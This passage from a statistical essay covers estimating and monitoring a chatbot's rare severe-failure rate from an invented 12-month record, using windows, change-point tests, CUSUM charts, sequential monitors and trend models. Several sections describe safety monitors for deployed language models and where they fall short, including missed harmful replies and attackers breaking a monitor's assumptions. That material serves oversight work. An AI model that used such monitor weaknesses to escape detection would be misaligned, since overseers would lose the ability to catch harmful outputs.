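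In the last four months alone, there were 8 failures in 40 million conversations, a rate of 0.20 per million with an upper bound of 0.361. The pooled bound would therefore support a claim that the rate is below 0.2 per million, but the bound for these four months would not.

The two estimates differ because they measure different things. If eₜ is the exposure in month t and λₜ is the failure rate in that month, the pooled estimate is on average equal to

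Σₜ λₜ eₜ / Σₜ eₜ

The pooled rate is the average of the past rates, weighted by exposure. Suppose exposure was the same every month and the true rate was 0.05 for eight months, then 0.20 for four. The weighted average is (8 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.20)/12 = 0.10, which was not the true rate in any month.

More data would not fix this. Ten times the traffic with the same pattern would produce 120 failures in 1.2 billion conversations. The estimate would still be 0.10, but the upper bound would fall from 0.162 to 0.116. The interval narrows around the average for the year, so the bound moves further below the current rate of 0.20.

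The pooled bound is also not a valid 95% upper bound on the current rate. A 95% bound should be too low in at most 5% of years, but this one is below the current rate of 0.20 whenever the year has 15 failures or fewer. With these true rates, the expected number of failures is 12, so the bound is too low in about 84% of years.

If the rate has fallen, the pooled estimate is higher than the current rate. US nuclear power is an example. *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Johnson and Ma, 2023) counts "general transients", which are unplanned reactor shutdowns that began without direct damage to the plant's ability to remove heat. It measures exposure in reactor critical years. One reactor critical year is one reactor sustaining a chain reaction for a full year. From 1988 to 2022, pressurized-water reactors had 1,971 of these shutdowns in about 2,077 reactor critical years,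 or 0.95 per reactor critical year. In 2022 alone, they had 21 in about 57, or 0.37 per year.

With so many events, the 95% interval around the pooled figure is narrow, from about 0.91 to 0.99, and lies far above the 2022 rate. An estimate that is too high can hide a deterioration. If the rate doubled from 0.37 to 0.74, it would still be below the pooled figure.

### The cost of a shorter window

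A windowed estimate uses only the most recent part of the record, so old evidence distorts it less, but it is based on fewer conversations. By the rule of three, a year with no failures in 120 million conversations would give an upper bound of 0.025 failures per million, while a month with no failures in 10 million would give an upper bound of 0.3 per million. A team that uses a one-month window therefore can't show that the rate is below 0.1 per million, even if the chatbot has no failures that month.

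These are the results for windows of different lengths, all ending in month 12:

| Window | Failures | Estimate per million | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month | 3 | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| Last 2 months | 5 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Last 4 months | 8 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Last 6 months | 9 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Last 8 months | 10 | 0.125 | 0.21 |
| All 12 months | 12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

Failure rates estimated from short windows are also noisy. An estimate based on only the latest month would have been zero in months 1, 3, 5 and 8. Even at a steady rate of 0.10 per million, 37% of months would have no failures.

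### The best window for a steady rise

If we assume the rate rises linearly, we can calculate the window length that best balances the problems of old evidence and too little evidence. Let λ be the current rate, s its rise per month, e the monthly exposure and W the window length in months.

The average rate in the window is the rate at its midpoint, W/2 months ago, so the estimate is too low by sW/2 on average. This bias grows with the window's length.

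Chance error shrinks with the window. The expected number of failures in the window is (λ − sW/2) × eW, and the variance of a Poisson count equals its expected value. Dividing by the square of the exposure, (eW)², gives the variance of the estimated rate:

(λ − sW/2)/(eW) = λ/(eW) − s/(2e)

The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus this variance:

s²W²/4 + λ/(eW) − s/(2e)

The last term does not depend on W. Setting the derivative of the other two to zero gives s²W/2 = λ/(eW²), and so

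W = (2λ/(e s²))^(1/3)

With λ = 0.2 per million, e = 10 million conversations a month and s = 0.02 per million per month, W is the cube root of 100, or about 4.6 months. The table shows how the two kinds of error trade off. The total is the square root of the expected squared error.

| Window | Bias | Chance error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.01 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| 3 months | 0.03 | 0.075 | 0.081 |
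| 5 months | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.074 |
| 8 months | 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.089 |
| 10 months | 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.105 |

The exact length matters little, since any window from three to six months has a total error within 10% of the best. But even the best window has a typical error of 0.074 on a rate of 0.2, or more than a third. (The table stops at ten months because the straight line reaches zero there.)

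A window that minimizes squared error may be unsuitable for an upper bound. With a five-month window, the average rate is 0.15 and the expected number of failures is 7.5. The bound falls below the current rate of 0.2 if there are four failures or fewer, which happens 13% of the time. Adding the bias, sW/2, to the bound would bring that probability back to 5% or less, if s is right.

The formula also shows which services need longer windows. If the rate rises by a fixed fraction g of its current level each month, then s = gλ and

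W = (2/(λ e g²))^(1/3)

The product λe is the current number of failures per month. With the same relative drift, a failure eight times as rare needs a window twice as long, about 9.3 months in this example. An assessor therefore has to rely on the oldest evidence for the rarest failures, which are often the most serious.

### When the drift is unknown

The formula requires s, which nobody knows in advance. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2024) studies the same compromise for averages in general and finds that when the drift per period has a known limit, the best window shrinks with the two-thirds power of that limit, as it does with s here. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) explains why the drift is hard to measure. If the distribution can change at every step, each version of it supplies only one observation,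 so the data can't directly show how far the distribution has moved.

An analyst can still compare windows. If the estimate from a long window differs from that of a shorter, more recent one by more than chance would explain, the long window probably contains outdated evidence. The adaptive method for averages measures this excess for every possible window, treating it as zero when chance could explain the whole difference, and picks a window with a good balance between the excess and the remaining chance error. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (2024) uses the largest excess over all shorter windows, so a recent shift that one comparison misses can still show up in another.

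A simplified version of the rule shows how little adaptive windows help with 12 failures. The whole-year estimate is 0.10 and the four-month estimate is 0.20, with standard errors of about 0.03 and 0.07. Allowing two standard errors for each gives a total allowance of 0.20, which is more than the difference of 0.10. The other short windows don't differ from the whole year by enough either, so the rule keeps all 12 months. With ten times the traffic and the same pattern, the allowance would shrink to about 0.06, and the rule would reject the whole-year window. Adaptive windows are therefore most useful for common failures, because data on rare ones can be too sparse to reveal a change, in which case the rule pools everything.

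### Calendar time, exposure and seasons

A window can cover a fixed period, such as the last four months, or a fixed amount of use, such as the last 40 million conversations. In the invented record these are the same because traffic is constant, but they can differ when traffic changes. Before the surge, Grok's account on X produced 35,000 images a day, so its latest million images covered about 29 days. During the surge it produced 489,000 a day, so a window of the latest million images would have contained only images from the surge after about two days.

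The same window updates too slowly when traffic falls. If the account then dropped to 50,000 images a day, the last million would include images from the surge for another 20 days, even if X had since blocked such requests. An assessor can avoid this by using the latest million images but excluding any older than, say, a week.

According to the formula, neither a fixed number of months nor a fixed number of conversations is ideal for the window when traffic changes. If traffic grows eightfold and the rate keeps rising at the same speed per month, the best window is half as long in months but contains four times as many conversations. The resulting estimate is both more current and more precise.

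Seasons also complicate the choice. The US Department of Energy's *OES ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) gives quarterly counts of incident reports. The first quarter of the fiscal year, October to December, had the lowest count or tied for the lowest every year. Over the four years it had 904 reports, compared with 1,103 in the fourth quarter. Someone using a one-quarter window would have seen a drop of 14% to 28% each autumn and might have credited it to a new safety measure. The counts come without a measure of exposure, so there may have been less work in those months.

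Comparing a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes much of this effect, as does using a window that covers whole years. Neither helps much with the chatbot, because its record contains each calendar month only once. The increase in months 9 to 12 could be lasting, or it could recur every autumn, for example when students return to school. A second year of data would help distinguish the two, but the users and attacks may also have changed by then.

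### Choosing the window after seeing the data

Estimates from the windows ending in month 12 range from 0.10 to 0.30 per million. An analyst who picks the window after seeing the results can therefore report a rate up to three times the lowest estimate without miscalculating.

This freedom also makes the upper bounds less reliable. Suppose the true rate is a steady 0.2 per million. An analyst calculates a 95% upper bound from the last month, the last two months and so on up to the whole year, then publishes the lowest. Each bound is below the true rate at most 5% of the time, but the lowest of the 12 is below it about 12% of the time.

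The choice of window can also exaggerate a risk. The four-month window above starts just where the failures begin to climb, so 0.20 looks like a more natural estimate than it would have seemed in advance. A three-month window would have given 0.23 and a five-month window 0.16. The estimate would be more trustworthy if the team had chosen the window's length before the year began. A team that didn't choose in advance can at least publish the results for several windows, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

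### Baseline periods for nuclear reactors

US nuclear regulators have faced this problem for decades, because reactors became more reliable and old records overstated current failure rates. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Baseline Risk Index for Initiating Events* (2007) gives a rule for choosing a baseline period, the stretch of data that represents current performance. The rule applies to "initiating events", the unplanned events that force a reactor to shut down.

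The analysts started with data from 1988 to 2002. For each type of event, they tested every period of at least five years ending in 2002 for a trend and chose the starting year with the weakest evidence of one. If an event had happened once or never, they used all 15 years. If it had happened twice, both times in the first three years, they started from the first year without an event. At a constant rate, two events would both fall in the first three of 15 years only about 4% of the time (3/15 squared), so they took this pattern as a sign that the rate had dropped.

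The baseline also determines how many events in a year count as a warning. For general transients at pressurized-water reactors, the regulators expected 46.6 events a year and set a limit of 60. If the baseline still held, the chance of reaching that limit would be 5%, so 60 or more events would be significant evidence that performance had worsened.

Johnson and Ma describe the aim as finding periods that are both stable and "representative of current industry conditions". Their baselines all end in 2020 but start anywhere from 1988 to 2016. Three of them show how the length varies:

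| Event | Baseline | Events | Reactor critical years | Events per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General transient, pressurized-water reactors | 2016–2020 | 126 | 300 | 0.42 |
| Loss of the outside power supply | 2009–2020 | 32 | 1,103 | 0.029 |
| Loss of a vital direct-current circuit | 1988–2020 | 2 | 2,952 | 0.0007 |

As in the formula, rarer events get longer windows. The rarest event has a 33-year baseline only because data on it are scarce. A trend test on only two events has almost no power, so the lack of a visible trend is poor evidence that the rate stayed the same.

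A rule like this limits the analysts' freedom to pick a convenient answer, but it still uses the data to choose the window. A period chosen because it shows little sign of a trend will look stable in later tests on the same data, so new data provide a fairer test. At the baseline rate, about five losses of outside power should have occurred in 2021 and 2022. Johnson and Ma record none, which would have less than a 1% chance of happening if the events were independent and the rate had stayed at its baseline. They also find a significant decline from 2013 to 2022, so the baseline rate was probably too high almost as soon as the baseline period ended.

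The regulators have changed their windows for equipment failures as well. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007) typically used data from 1998 to 2002. Later updates kept the 1998 start and added new years, so the window grew to 13 years and then 18. For the 2020 update, Idaho National Laboratory, which analyzes the data for the commission, switched to the latest 15 years, 2006 to 2020. It wanted the results to reflect recent performance but still be based on enough data, and it kept longer periods for many of the rarer initiating events.

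Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* says the switch followed comments from the industry and continued improvement in the industry's performance. Plant operators benefit from lower estimated failure rates, so they had an interest in dropping the older years. The change was still reasonable, because the improvement was real and a general 15-year rule leaves less room for favorable choices than picking a period for each component. The change would be more convincing if the regulators kept the same rule when performance got worse.

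A rolling window moves only when someone updates it. Idaho National Laboratory revises these estimates every four or five years, and its *Reactor Operational Experience Results and Databases* gave around 2026 as the date for the next revision. Just before that revision, the newest data in use would be about five years old and the oldest about 20. Reactors change slowly enough for this schedule to work, but a chatbot's use can change within days, as Grok's did, so its window would need updating far more often.

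## The same record tested for an abrupt change

The invented record has four failures in months 1 to 8 and eight in months 9 to 12. If the failure rate jumped after month 8, only the last four months reflect the current service, but if there was no jump, discarding the first eight months wastes two thirds of the data. Change-point methods measure how strongly the counts support a jump, and some also estimate when it happened.

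### A known date

Suppose the team knew, before counting any failures, that a new jailbreak had started to circulate at the beginning of month 9. (Grok's editing button had a known launch date of this kind.) The last four months contain a third of the year's conversations, so at a constant rate each failure has a one-in-three chance of falling in them. The probability that at least 8 of the 12 do so is

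Σ C(12, j) × (1/3)ʲ × (2/3)¹²⁻ʲ = 0.019

where j runs from 8 to 12 and C(12, j) is the number of ways to choose j failures out of 12.

The likelihood-ratio statistic leads to a similar answer. It compares how probable the counts are with two separate rates and with one shared rate. At a shared rate, the team would expect eight failures in the first part and four in the second, so the statistic is

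2 × [4 ln(4/8) + 8 ln(8/4)] = 5.55

For a date chosen in advance, chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time and one above 5.55 about 2% of the time.

This is fairly good evidence that the rate rose, but the size of the rise is very uncertain. The best estimate is a fourfold increase, with a 95% interval from 1.1-fold to 18-fold.

### A date picked from the data

If the team had no date in mind, it would probably try them all. These are the statistics for a change after each month:

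| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 5.55 | 5.98 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The largest value, 5.98, is for a change after month 9. If the rate were constant, a date fixed in advance would give a value that high about 1.4% of the time. But the team chose the highest value from 11 dates, which makes a value that high more likely to occur by chance. Loader (1992), in *A Log-Linear Model for a Poisson Process Change Point*, notes that the standard theory isn't valid for this test. If the rate never changed, there is no true date to estimate, and the fitted date depends only on where chance made the counts most uneven.

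The team can use simulation to correct for having searched 11 dates. It scatters 12 failures at random over 12 equal months, calculates the statistic for every date, records the largest, and repeats this many thousands of times. The largest statistic is 5.98 or more in about 13% of these constant-rate years, roughly nine times the uncorrected figure. If the team counts only rises in the failure rate, the share is about 6%. Half of those years have no failures in the first three months, which alone produces a statistic of 6.9.

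The simulation has to repeat everything the team did with the real data. If the team also tried three definitions of a severe failure and kept the most striking result, it must do the same for each simulated year. In *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process*, Akman and Raftery (1986) also used simulation to check how their tests and estimates for a single change perform on small samples, because their formulas are strictly accurate only for large ones.

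### Averaging over possible dates

Unlike a significance test, a Bayesian model can estimate the current rate. It gives each possible date of the change a probability and averages over all of them. Achcar, Loibel and Andrade, in *Interfailure Data with Constant Hazard Function in the Presence of Change-Points*, credit the Bayesian model for a Poisson process with one change to Adrian Raftery and V. E. Akman, who applied it in 1986 to British coal-mining disasters.

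Lopes's *Gibbs sampler* (2014) fits the same kind of model to yearly counts of these disasters from 1851 to 1962. The average was 3.1 a year up to 1891 and 0.9 afterward. With more than a century of data and a threefold drop, the model puts the change between 1886 and 1895 with 95% probability.

For the chatbot, let m be the last month before the change and s the number of failures up to then. The model needs a prior, a statement of which rates are plausible before seeing the data. Here the prior for each rate is an exponential distribution with a mean of one failure a month. Averaging the Poisson probability over this prior gives a factor of s!/(m + 1)ˢ⁺¹ for the months before the change, and a matching factor for the months after it. The weight of each date is therefore proportional to

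s! × (12 − s)! / [(m + 1)ˢ⁺¹ × (13 − m)¹³⁻ˢ]

If the team starts with a 50% probability that the rate never changed and divides the other 50% equally among the 11 dates, the record raises the probability of a change to 71%. If there was a change, the probability is 22% that it came after month 9 and 20% that it came after month 8. No other date has more than 10%.

The estimate of the current rate depends on the date of the change and equals (13 − s)/(13 − m) failures a month. For a change after month 8, this is 9/5 failures a month, or 0.18 per million conversations. It is 0.20 per million for a change after month 9 and 0.10 for no change. Averaged over all the possibilities, the estimate is 0.15 per million, with a 95% probability that the current rate is below 0.28. This estimate and upper bound lie between the pooled figures (0.10 and 0.16) and those from the four-month window (0.20 and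 0.36), because it's unclear from the record which months are still relevant.

The probability of a change depends heavily on the prior. Lopes treats "no change" as one more possible date, which in this record would give it a prior probability of 1 in 12. The probability of a change would then be 96%, but the prior alone would put it at 92%. The estimated current rate is less sensitive to the prior and would rise only from 0.15 to 0.16. The model also assumes a constant rate on each side of a single jump, so it will produce a likely date even if failures increased gradually.

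### Updating the estimate each month

A service can change more than once, and its operators want to know about each change before the year ends. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) addresses both needs by tracking the run length, which is the time since the last change. Each month, the current run either grows by one month or ends and is replaced by a new run with a new rate. The analyst has to choose the probability that the run ends, called the hazard.

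The method keeps a probability for every possible run length. When a new count arrives, it calculates how probable that count was under each run length, using only the data from that run. It multiplies the run length's old probability by the probability of the count, then splits the result between the run continuing and a new run starting, according to the hazard. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Run lengths under which the count was more probable gain probability relative to the others.

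With a hazard of 1 in 12 (one change a year on average) and the same prior for the rates as before, the probability that a single run covers the whole record develops as follows:

| After month | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change so far | 62% | 59% | 49% | 38% | 21% |

By month 12, there is a 51% probability that the current run is at most four months old. The estimated current rate is 0.16 per million, close to the single-change model's estimate. The method doesn't require choosing a window, because it averages over windows of every length and gives more weight to the short ones as evidence of a change builds up.

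### An alarm that adds up the excess

Many teams only need a rule for when to investigate. The CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum"), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the failures in excess of an allowance k and never goes below zero:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + nₜ − k)

Here nₜ is the number of failures in month t. The allowance depends on the rise the team wants to catch. For a rise from 0.05 to 0.20 per million, or from 0.5 to 2 failures a month,

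k = (2 − 0.5) / ln(2/0.5) = 1.08

If traffic varied, k would have to vary in proportion. With this k, the counts since S last left zero are 4^S times as probable at the higher rate as at the lower one. When S is 3, for example, they are 4³ = 64 times as probable.

For this record, S stays at zero through month 9, then reaches 0.92, 1.84 and 3.75 in months 10, 11 and 12. With a threshold of 3, the alarm therefore goes off in month 12, the fourth month of the apparent higher rate.

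A lower threshold gives earlier warnings but more false ones. *Control Charts for Poisson Counts based on the Stein-Chen Identity* (2023) describes the usual measure, the average run length, which is the average number of counts up to the first alarm. It should be long while the rate is normal and short once the rate has risen. For this chart, the averages are:

| Threshold | Time to a false alarm at 0.05 per million | Delay at 0.20 per million | Alarm in the record |
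|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years | 2.5 months | Month 11 |
| 2 | 15 years | 3.5 months | Month 12 |
| 3 | 53 years | 4.5 months | Month 12 |
| 4 | 187 years | 5.5 months | None |

Raising the threshold by one point delays the alarm by about a month and makes false alarms three to four times as rare. With a threshold of 3, the service would have about nine severe failures at the higher rate before the alarm. Checking daily would save a few weeks at most, because it takes several failures to trigger the alarm.

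The CUSUM chart detects the rise sooner because it carries over information from earlier months. A rule that raises an alarm in any month with four or more failures would give a false alarm about once every 48 years, similar to a CUSUM threshold of 3, but would take seven months on average to detect the rise instead of 4.5. It would not have raised an alarm during this record.

The false-alarm figures assume a normal rate of 0.05 per million, which is estimated from only four failures. If the normal rate were a steady 0.10, a threshold of 3 would produce a false alarm about every two years. The example also takes both rates from the record it monitors, so the alarm in month 12 is not independent evidence of a rise. A real team would set up the chart with earlier data. *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) describes a way to set the threshold without assuming Poisson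 counts, by resampling blocks of past data and adjusting the threshold until false alarms are as rare as intended.

### Monitors for continuous checking

Repeated testing makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on each month's new data, will raise at least one false alarm in 46% of years in which the failure rate is constant. Recent methods for monitoring AI models limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, no matter how often the test is run.

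Many of these tests work like a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the odds are fair, and the bettor has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 units. A team that raises an alarm at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

This strong guarantee makes the monitor slow when the change comes late. Suppose a bettor bets from month 1 that the failure rate is 0.20 per million rather than 0.05. The quiet months leave the bettor with 0.0016 units after month 8, and the later failures bring this back to only 0.26 by month 12. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure instead adds a new bettor with one unit each month and sums everyone's money. The sum reaches 9, 36 and 522 in months 10 to 12, so it would have crossed a threshold of 500 in month 12. With that threshold, the average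 time before a false alarm is at least 500 months. This guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually come.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) builds such bets from a model's prediction errors. It ranks each new error among those on earlier cases with known answers. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so betting on unusual ranks makes no profit on average. To tolerate mild changes in the mix of inputs, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the new ones. A second monitor tracks only the inputs, to help distinguish a new mix from a new relationship between inputs and correct answers.

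In one test on medical spending data, the researchers made a harmless change to the mix of cases after the first 500. The standard betting method raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. The researchers then introduced harmful changes into three datasets and compared WATCH with an earlier method, allowing each a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. WATCH detected the changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 cases, and the earlier method after 537, 603 and 803. With the weaker kind of guarantee, WATCH's advantage was much smaller, and on one dataset the earlier method was slightly faster.

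All these experiments used fairly small models on tabular or image data. WATCH also requires the correct answer for every case it monitors, which a chatbot developer rarely has. Its guarantee holds only if new cases do not depend on the order of earlier ones, a condition missing from the paper's first four versions. Attackers who react to the latest patch could easily violate this condition.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents the earlier method. Its basic test raises an alarm when the average error rate since deployment is clearly above the original rate plus a tolerance. Like the pooled estimate, this average responds slowly to a change after a long stable period. If the rate quadrupled after month 8, the average would only have doubled by the end of month 12, so a monitor that tolerates a doubling would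 not be expected to raise an alarm by then.

Several groups have tried to reduce the need for labels. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replaced true errors with estimated ones. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, monitored image classifiers that keep adjusting after deployment, using the model's uncertainty as a sign of likely errors. Their monitor needed 1,000 labeled examples from before deployment and none afterward. It flagged severe image noise in fewer than 25 steps and raised no alarms when nothing had changed.

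The method assumes that the model's uncertainty still separates right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, and checking this requires labels from after deployment. The assumption held in nearly all the experiments. The one lasting violation occurred under severe noise, in a model that did not adjust itself, so the assumption may also fail for a chatbot with fixed weights.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many machine labels in each period. Suppose a language model acting as a judge flags 3% of 10,000 responses as bad. On a separate sample of 200 responses, it flags seven (3.5%), while human reviewers flag five (2.5%). The judge's rate is one percentage point too high on that sample, so the corrected estimate is 3% − 1% = 2%. The correction works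 even with a poor judge, but the estimate is then less precise.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, study a different kind of alarm that stops a single response or conversation as it goes wrong. A second model scores the text as it appears, and the alarm goes off when the score falls below a threshold. They use labeled examples to set the threshold so that the monitor interrupts no more than a chosen share of safe conversations.

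On math problems, this simple rule caught wrong solutions about halfway through, earlier than more complex monitors did, although some of those monitors caught more errors. On conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, it caught fewer than 80% of the harmful ones. The limit on false alarms holds only if the labeled examples come from the same distribution as current use, so it may no longer hold when the operational profile changes. The monitor does not track the failure rate from month to month, but a team could plot its alarm counts on a CUSUM chart.

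None of these methods solves the problem of very rare failures. At 0.2 severe failures per million conversations, a random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain one only about 2% of the time, however well people labeled the sample. The methods are better suited to common problems, such as wrong answers or needless refusals.

### More failures or better reporting

An alarm shows that the counts have changed, but it doesn't identify the cause. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists possible causes including new kinds of prompts, model updates, and changes to the tools or documents a model uses. The team may also have become better at finding failures. What the chart receives is

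confirmed failures = exposure × failure rate × share of failures found

Suppose the chatbot's true rate was 0.20 per million all year, but reviewers found only a quarter of the failures until month 8 and all of them afterward. The expected counts would be the same as if reviewers had found every failure and the rate had risen from 0.05 to 0.20. No test on the counts alone can distinguish these explanations, however much data there is. A better reporting form, a new classifier or a news story that prompts users to complain could each increase the share of failures found.

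The team can test whether better detection explains the change by applying the new review process to old conversations. If reviewers had found only a quarter of the failures in the first eight months, those months would contain about 16 failures instead of four, and a second search should find about 12 more. If it finds none, better detection is an unlikely explanation. This test works only if the company kept the conversations and the new process can find the failures without users' complaints.

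A team can also plant known failures among the conversations under review and measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught 10 of 40 in month 6 and 36 of 40 in month 11, most of a fourfold rise in the failure count would come from better detection. This does not measure whether users report failures, so a team that relies on complaints also needs to review a random sample of conversations.

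Reporting delays can hide a real rise in failures. If half of all failures take more than a month to confirm, the latest month's count will be about half its final value, and a CUSUM chart that uses it will signal the rise late. The team should date each failure by when it happened and recalculate the chart as late reports arrive.

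## The same record with a gradually changing rate

The chatbot's failure rate may also have risen gradually over the year, as a jailbreak slowly spread or the mix of users shifted. Then there would be no single date of change to find. Trend models fit a curve to the whole record, while time-varying rate models let the rate change slightly each month and re-estimate it as new counts arrive.

### The Laplace test

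If the rate is constant and traffic is steady, each failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the year, so the average failure time should be close to month 6. The Laplace test measures how far the average is from that midpoint. The record has only monthly counts, so we can place each failure in the middle of its month, at 1.5 for the failure in month 2 and 11.5 for the three in month 12. The average is then 8.33. For n failures over τ months, the test statistic is

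U = (average time − τ/2) / (τ/√(12n)) = (8.33 − 6) / (12/√144) = 2.33

If the rate were constant, U would fall this far from zero, in either direction, about 2% of the time. The test doesn't involve searching for a date, so it needs no correction like the one that raised the change-point result to 13%. If traffic had grown during the year, the team would have to place each failure by the number of conversations before it instead of by month, because growing traffic alone would put more failures late in the year.

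Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, notes that the test is the best for detecting a rate that rises or falls exponentially. However, a significant result shows only that the failures did not follow a Poisson process with a constant rate. A sudden jump in the rate or a clustering of failures can also produce a high U. If the rate rises and then falls back after a patch, the average failure time may stay near the midpoint, and the test would miss the change. Kvaløy and Lindqvist (2018), in *A Class of Tests for Trend in Time Censored Recurrent Event Data*, found that a test of the Anderson-Darling type, which compares the whole pattern of failure times with an even spread, works well both for rates that move in one direction and for rates that reverse.

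### Two curves and their forecasts

The log-linear model assumes that the rate changes by the same percentage every month, so the expected count in month t is exp(a + bt). Fitting it to the record gives b = 0.217, or growth of 24% a month, with a 95% interval from 3% to 51%. The fitted rate for month 12 is 0.25 per million.

The power-law model comes from the study of reliability growth, in which engineers track how a product improves as they fix its faults. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability* lists it among the standard growth models. It assumes that the expected total number of failures by time t is proportional to t^β. If β is below 1, the failures are thinning out, and if it is above 1, they are becoming more frequent. With the failures at mid-month times Tᵢ, the estimate is

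β = n / Σ ln(τ/Tᵢ) = 12/5.91 = 2.03

With β so close to 2, the rate rises in almost a straight line and reaches 0.19 per million in month 12. The two models give similar pictures of the past year, but their forecasts soon diverge:

| Expected failures | Month 12 | Month 15 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | 2.5 | 4.9 | 34 |
| Power law | 1.9 | 2.5 | 4.1 |

The counts are only 1.6 times as probable under the fitted log-linear model, which is little reason to prefer either forecast. They also don't show that the rise was gradual. A jump after month 9, which would imply a flat rate from then on, fits about as well, with a likelihood-ratio statistic of 5.98 compared with 5.8 for the log-linear model. Even if the log-linear model is right, the 95% interval for the expected count in month 15 runs from 1.3 to 18.

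The power law fit also depends on the date from which time is measured. If the chatbot had already run for a year without failures before the record began, β would be 5.6 and the forecast for month 15 would rise from 2.5 to 4.4.

Either trend can end abruptly. A patch may block the jailbreak causing it, as OpenAI's apparently did for many jailbreaks against GPT-3.5 in 2023. A trend that comes from a growing kind of use must also eventually slow. If all the failures came from a kind of use that now makes up 20% of conversations, its share could grow at most fivefold. Growing at 24% a month, it would reach that limit in a little over seven months, and the failure rate could not reach the log-linear forecast for month 24 without some other cause.

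Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, show a sensible way to treat such forecasts. They applied eight growth models to the 528 times Waymo's test cars handed control to a human driver. The models gave different forecasts of how far the cars would drive before the next handover, so the researchers scored each model on how well it had predicted earlier ones. They also corrected the models' systematic errors, which brought most of the forecasts closer together. But they warn that a good score can't justify high confidence in a forecast made after the latest change to the cars. If that change made failures much more frequent, the data wouldn't show it until the next failure.

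### A filter that discounts old evidence

A discounted gamma filter makes no forecast of a continuing rise. It keeps running totals of failures and exposure, and each month it multiplies both by a discount factor before adding the new month's figures. With a factor of 0.8,

failures: rₜ = 0.8 rₜ₋₁ + nₜ

exposure: cₜ = 0.8 cₜ₋₁ + eₜ

and the estimated rate is rₜ/cₜ. If both totals start at zero, the chatbot's record ends with 7.26 effective failures in 46.6 million effective conversations, or 0.156 per million. The estimate was 0.051 after month 8, and then rose to 0.062, 0.093, 0.116 and 0.156.

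*Scalable Bayesian Modeling, Monitoring and Analysis of Dynamic Network Flow Data* (Chen, Irie and colleagues, 2016) sets out the theory and uses the filter to follow visitors around a news website. The rate has a gamma distribution with mean r/c. Multiplying both totals by 0.8 doesn't change the mean but widens the distribution, because the rate may have changed since the last count. For the chatbot, the estimated rate in month 12 is 0.156 per million, with a 95% upper limit of 0.26. With no new data, the estimate for month 15 is the same, but the limit rises to 0.31.

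The discount factor reduces the weight of older months gradually instead of dropping them at a cutoff, as a window does. The latest month has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.8, then 0.64, and so on down to 0.09 for month 1. After a long run, the filter's estimate has the same average age and the same chance error as one from a nine-month window. Its upper limit is more conservative because it is calculated as if there were only five months of data (1/(1 − 0.8)). The filter responds slowly to a sudden change in the rate. If the rate had changed after month 8, months 1 to 8 would still carry 37% of the weight at the end of month 12.

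An analyst can choose the factor by checking how well each candidate would have predicted every count from the earlier ones. *Power Weighted Densities for Time Series Data* (2014) recommends this approach, and Chen and colleagues use it too. Each month the filter assigns a probability to every possible next count, and a candidate's score is the product of the probabilities assigned to the counts that occurred. The filter can't start from zero here, because after a first month without failures it would assign any later failure a probability of zero. For the results below, it starts from the prior used for the change-point model, which is equivalent to having observed one failure in 10 million conversations.

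| Discount factor | Score relative to 0.8 | Current rate per million | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The record is most probable under a discount factor of 0.8, but only twice as probable as under 0.6 and only slightly more probable than with no discounting. Chen and colleagues could base their choice of factor on 110 counts in each series, many of them much larger than the counts here. With 12 small counts, the choice is mostly a judgment about how fast use is changing, and it moves the upper limit from 0.15 to 0.38.

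Long periods without failures cause a different problem. If the chatbot had no failures for the next two years, the effective failures would shrink to 0.03 while the effective exposure stayed near 50 million. The filter's upper limit would fall to about 0.003 per million. This is lower than the 0.0125 per million that the rule of three gives for all 240 million conversations in those two years, even though the filter discounts older data. Chen and colleagues deal with this by moving the discount factor toward 1 when few effective failures remain.

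### A random walk on the log rate

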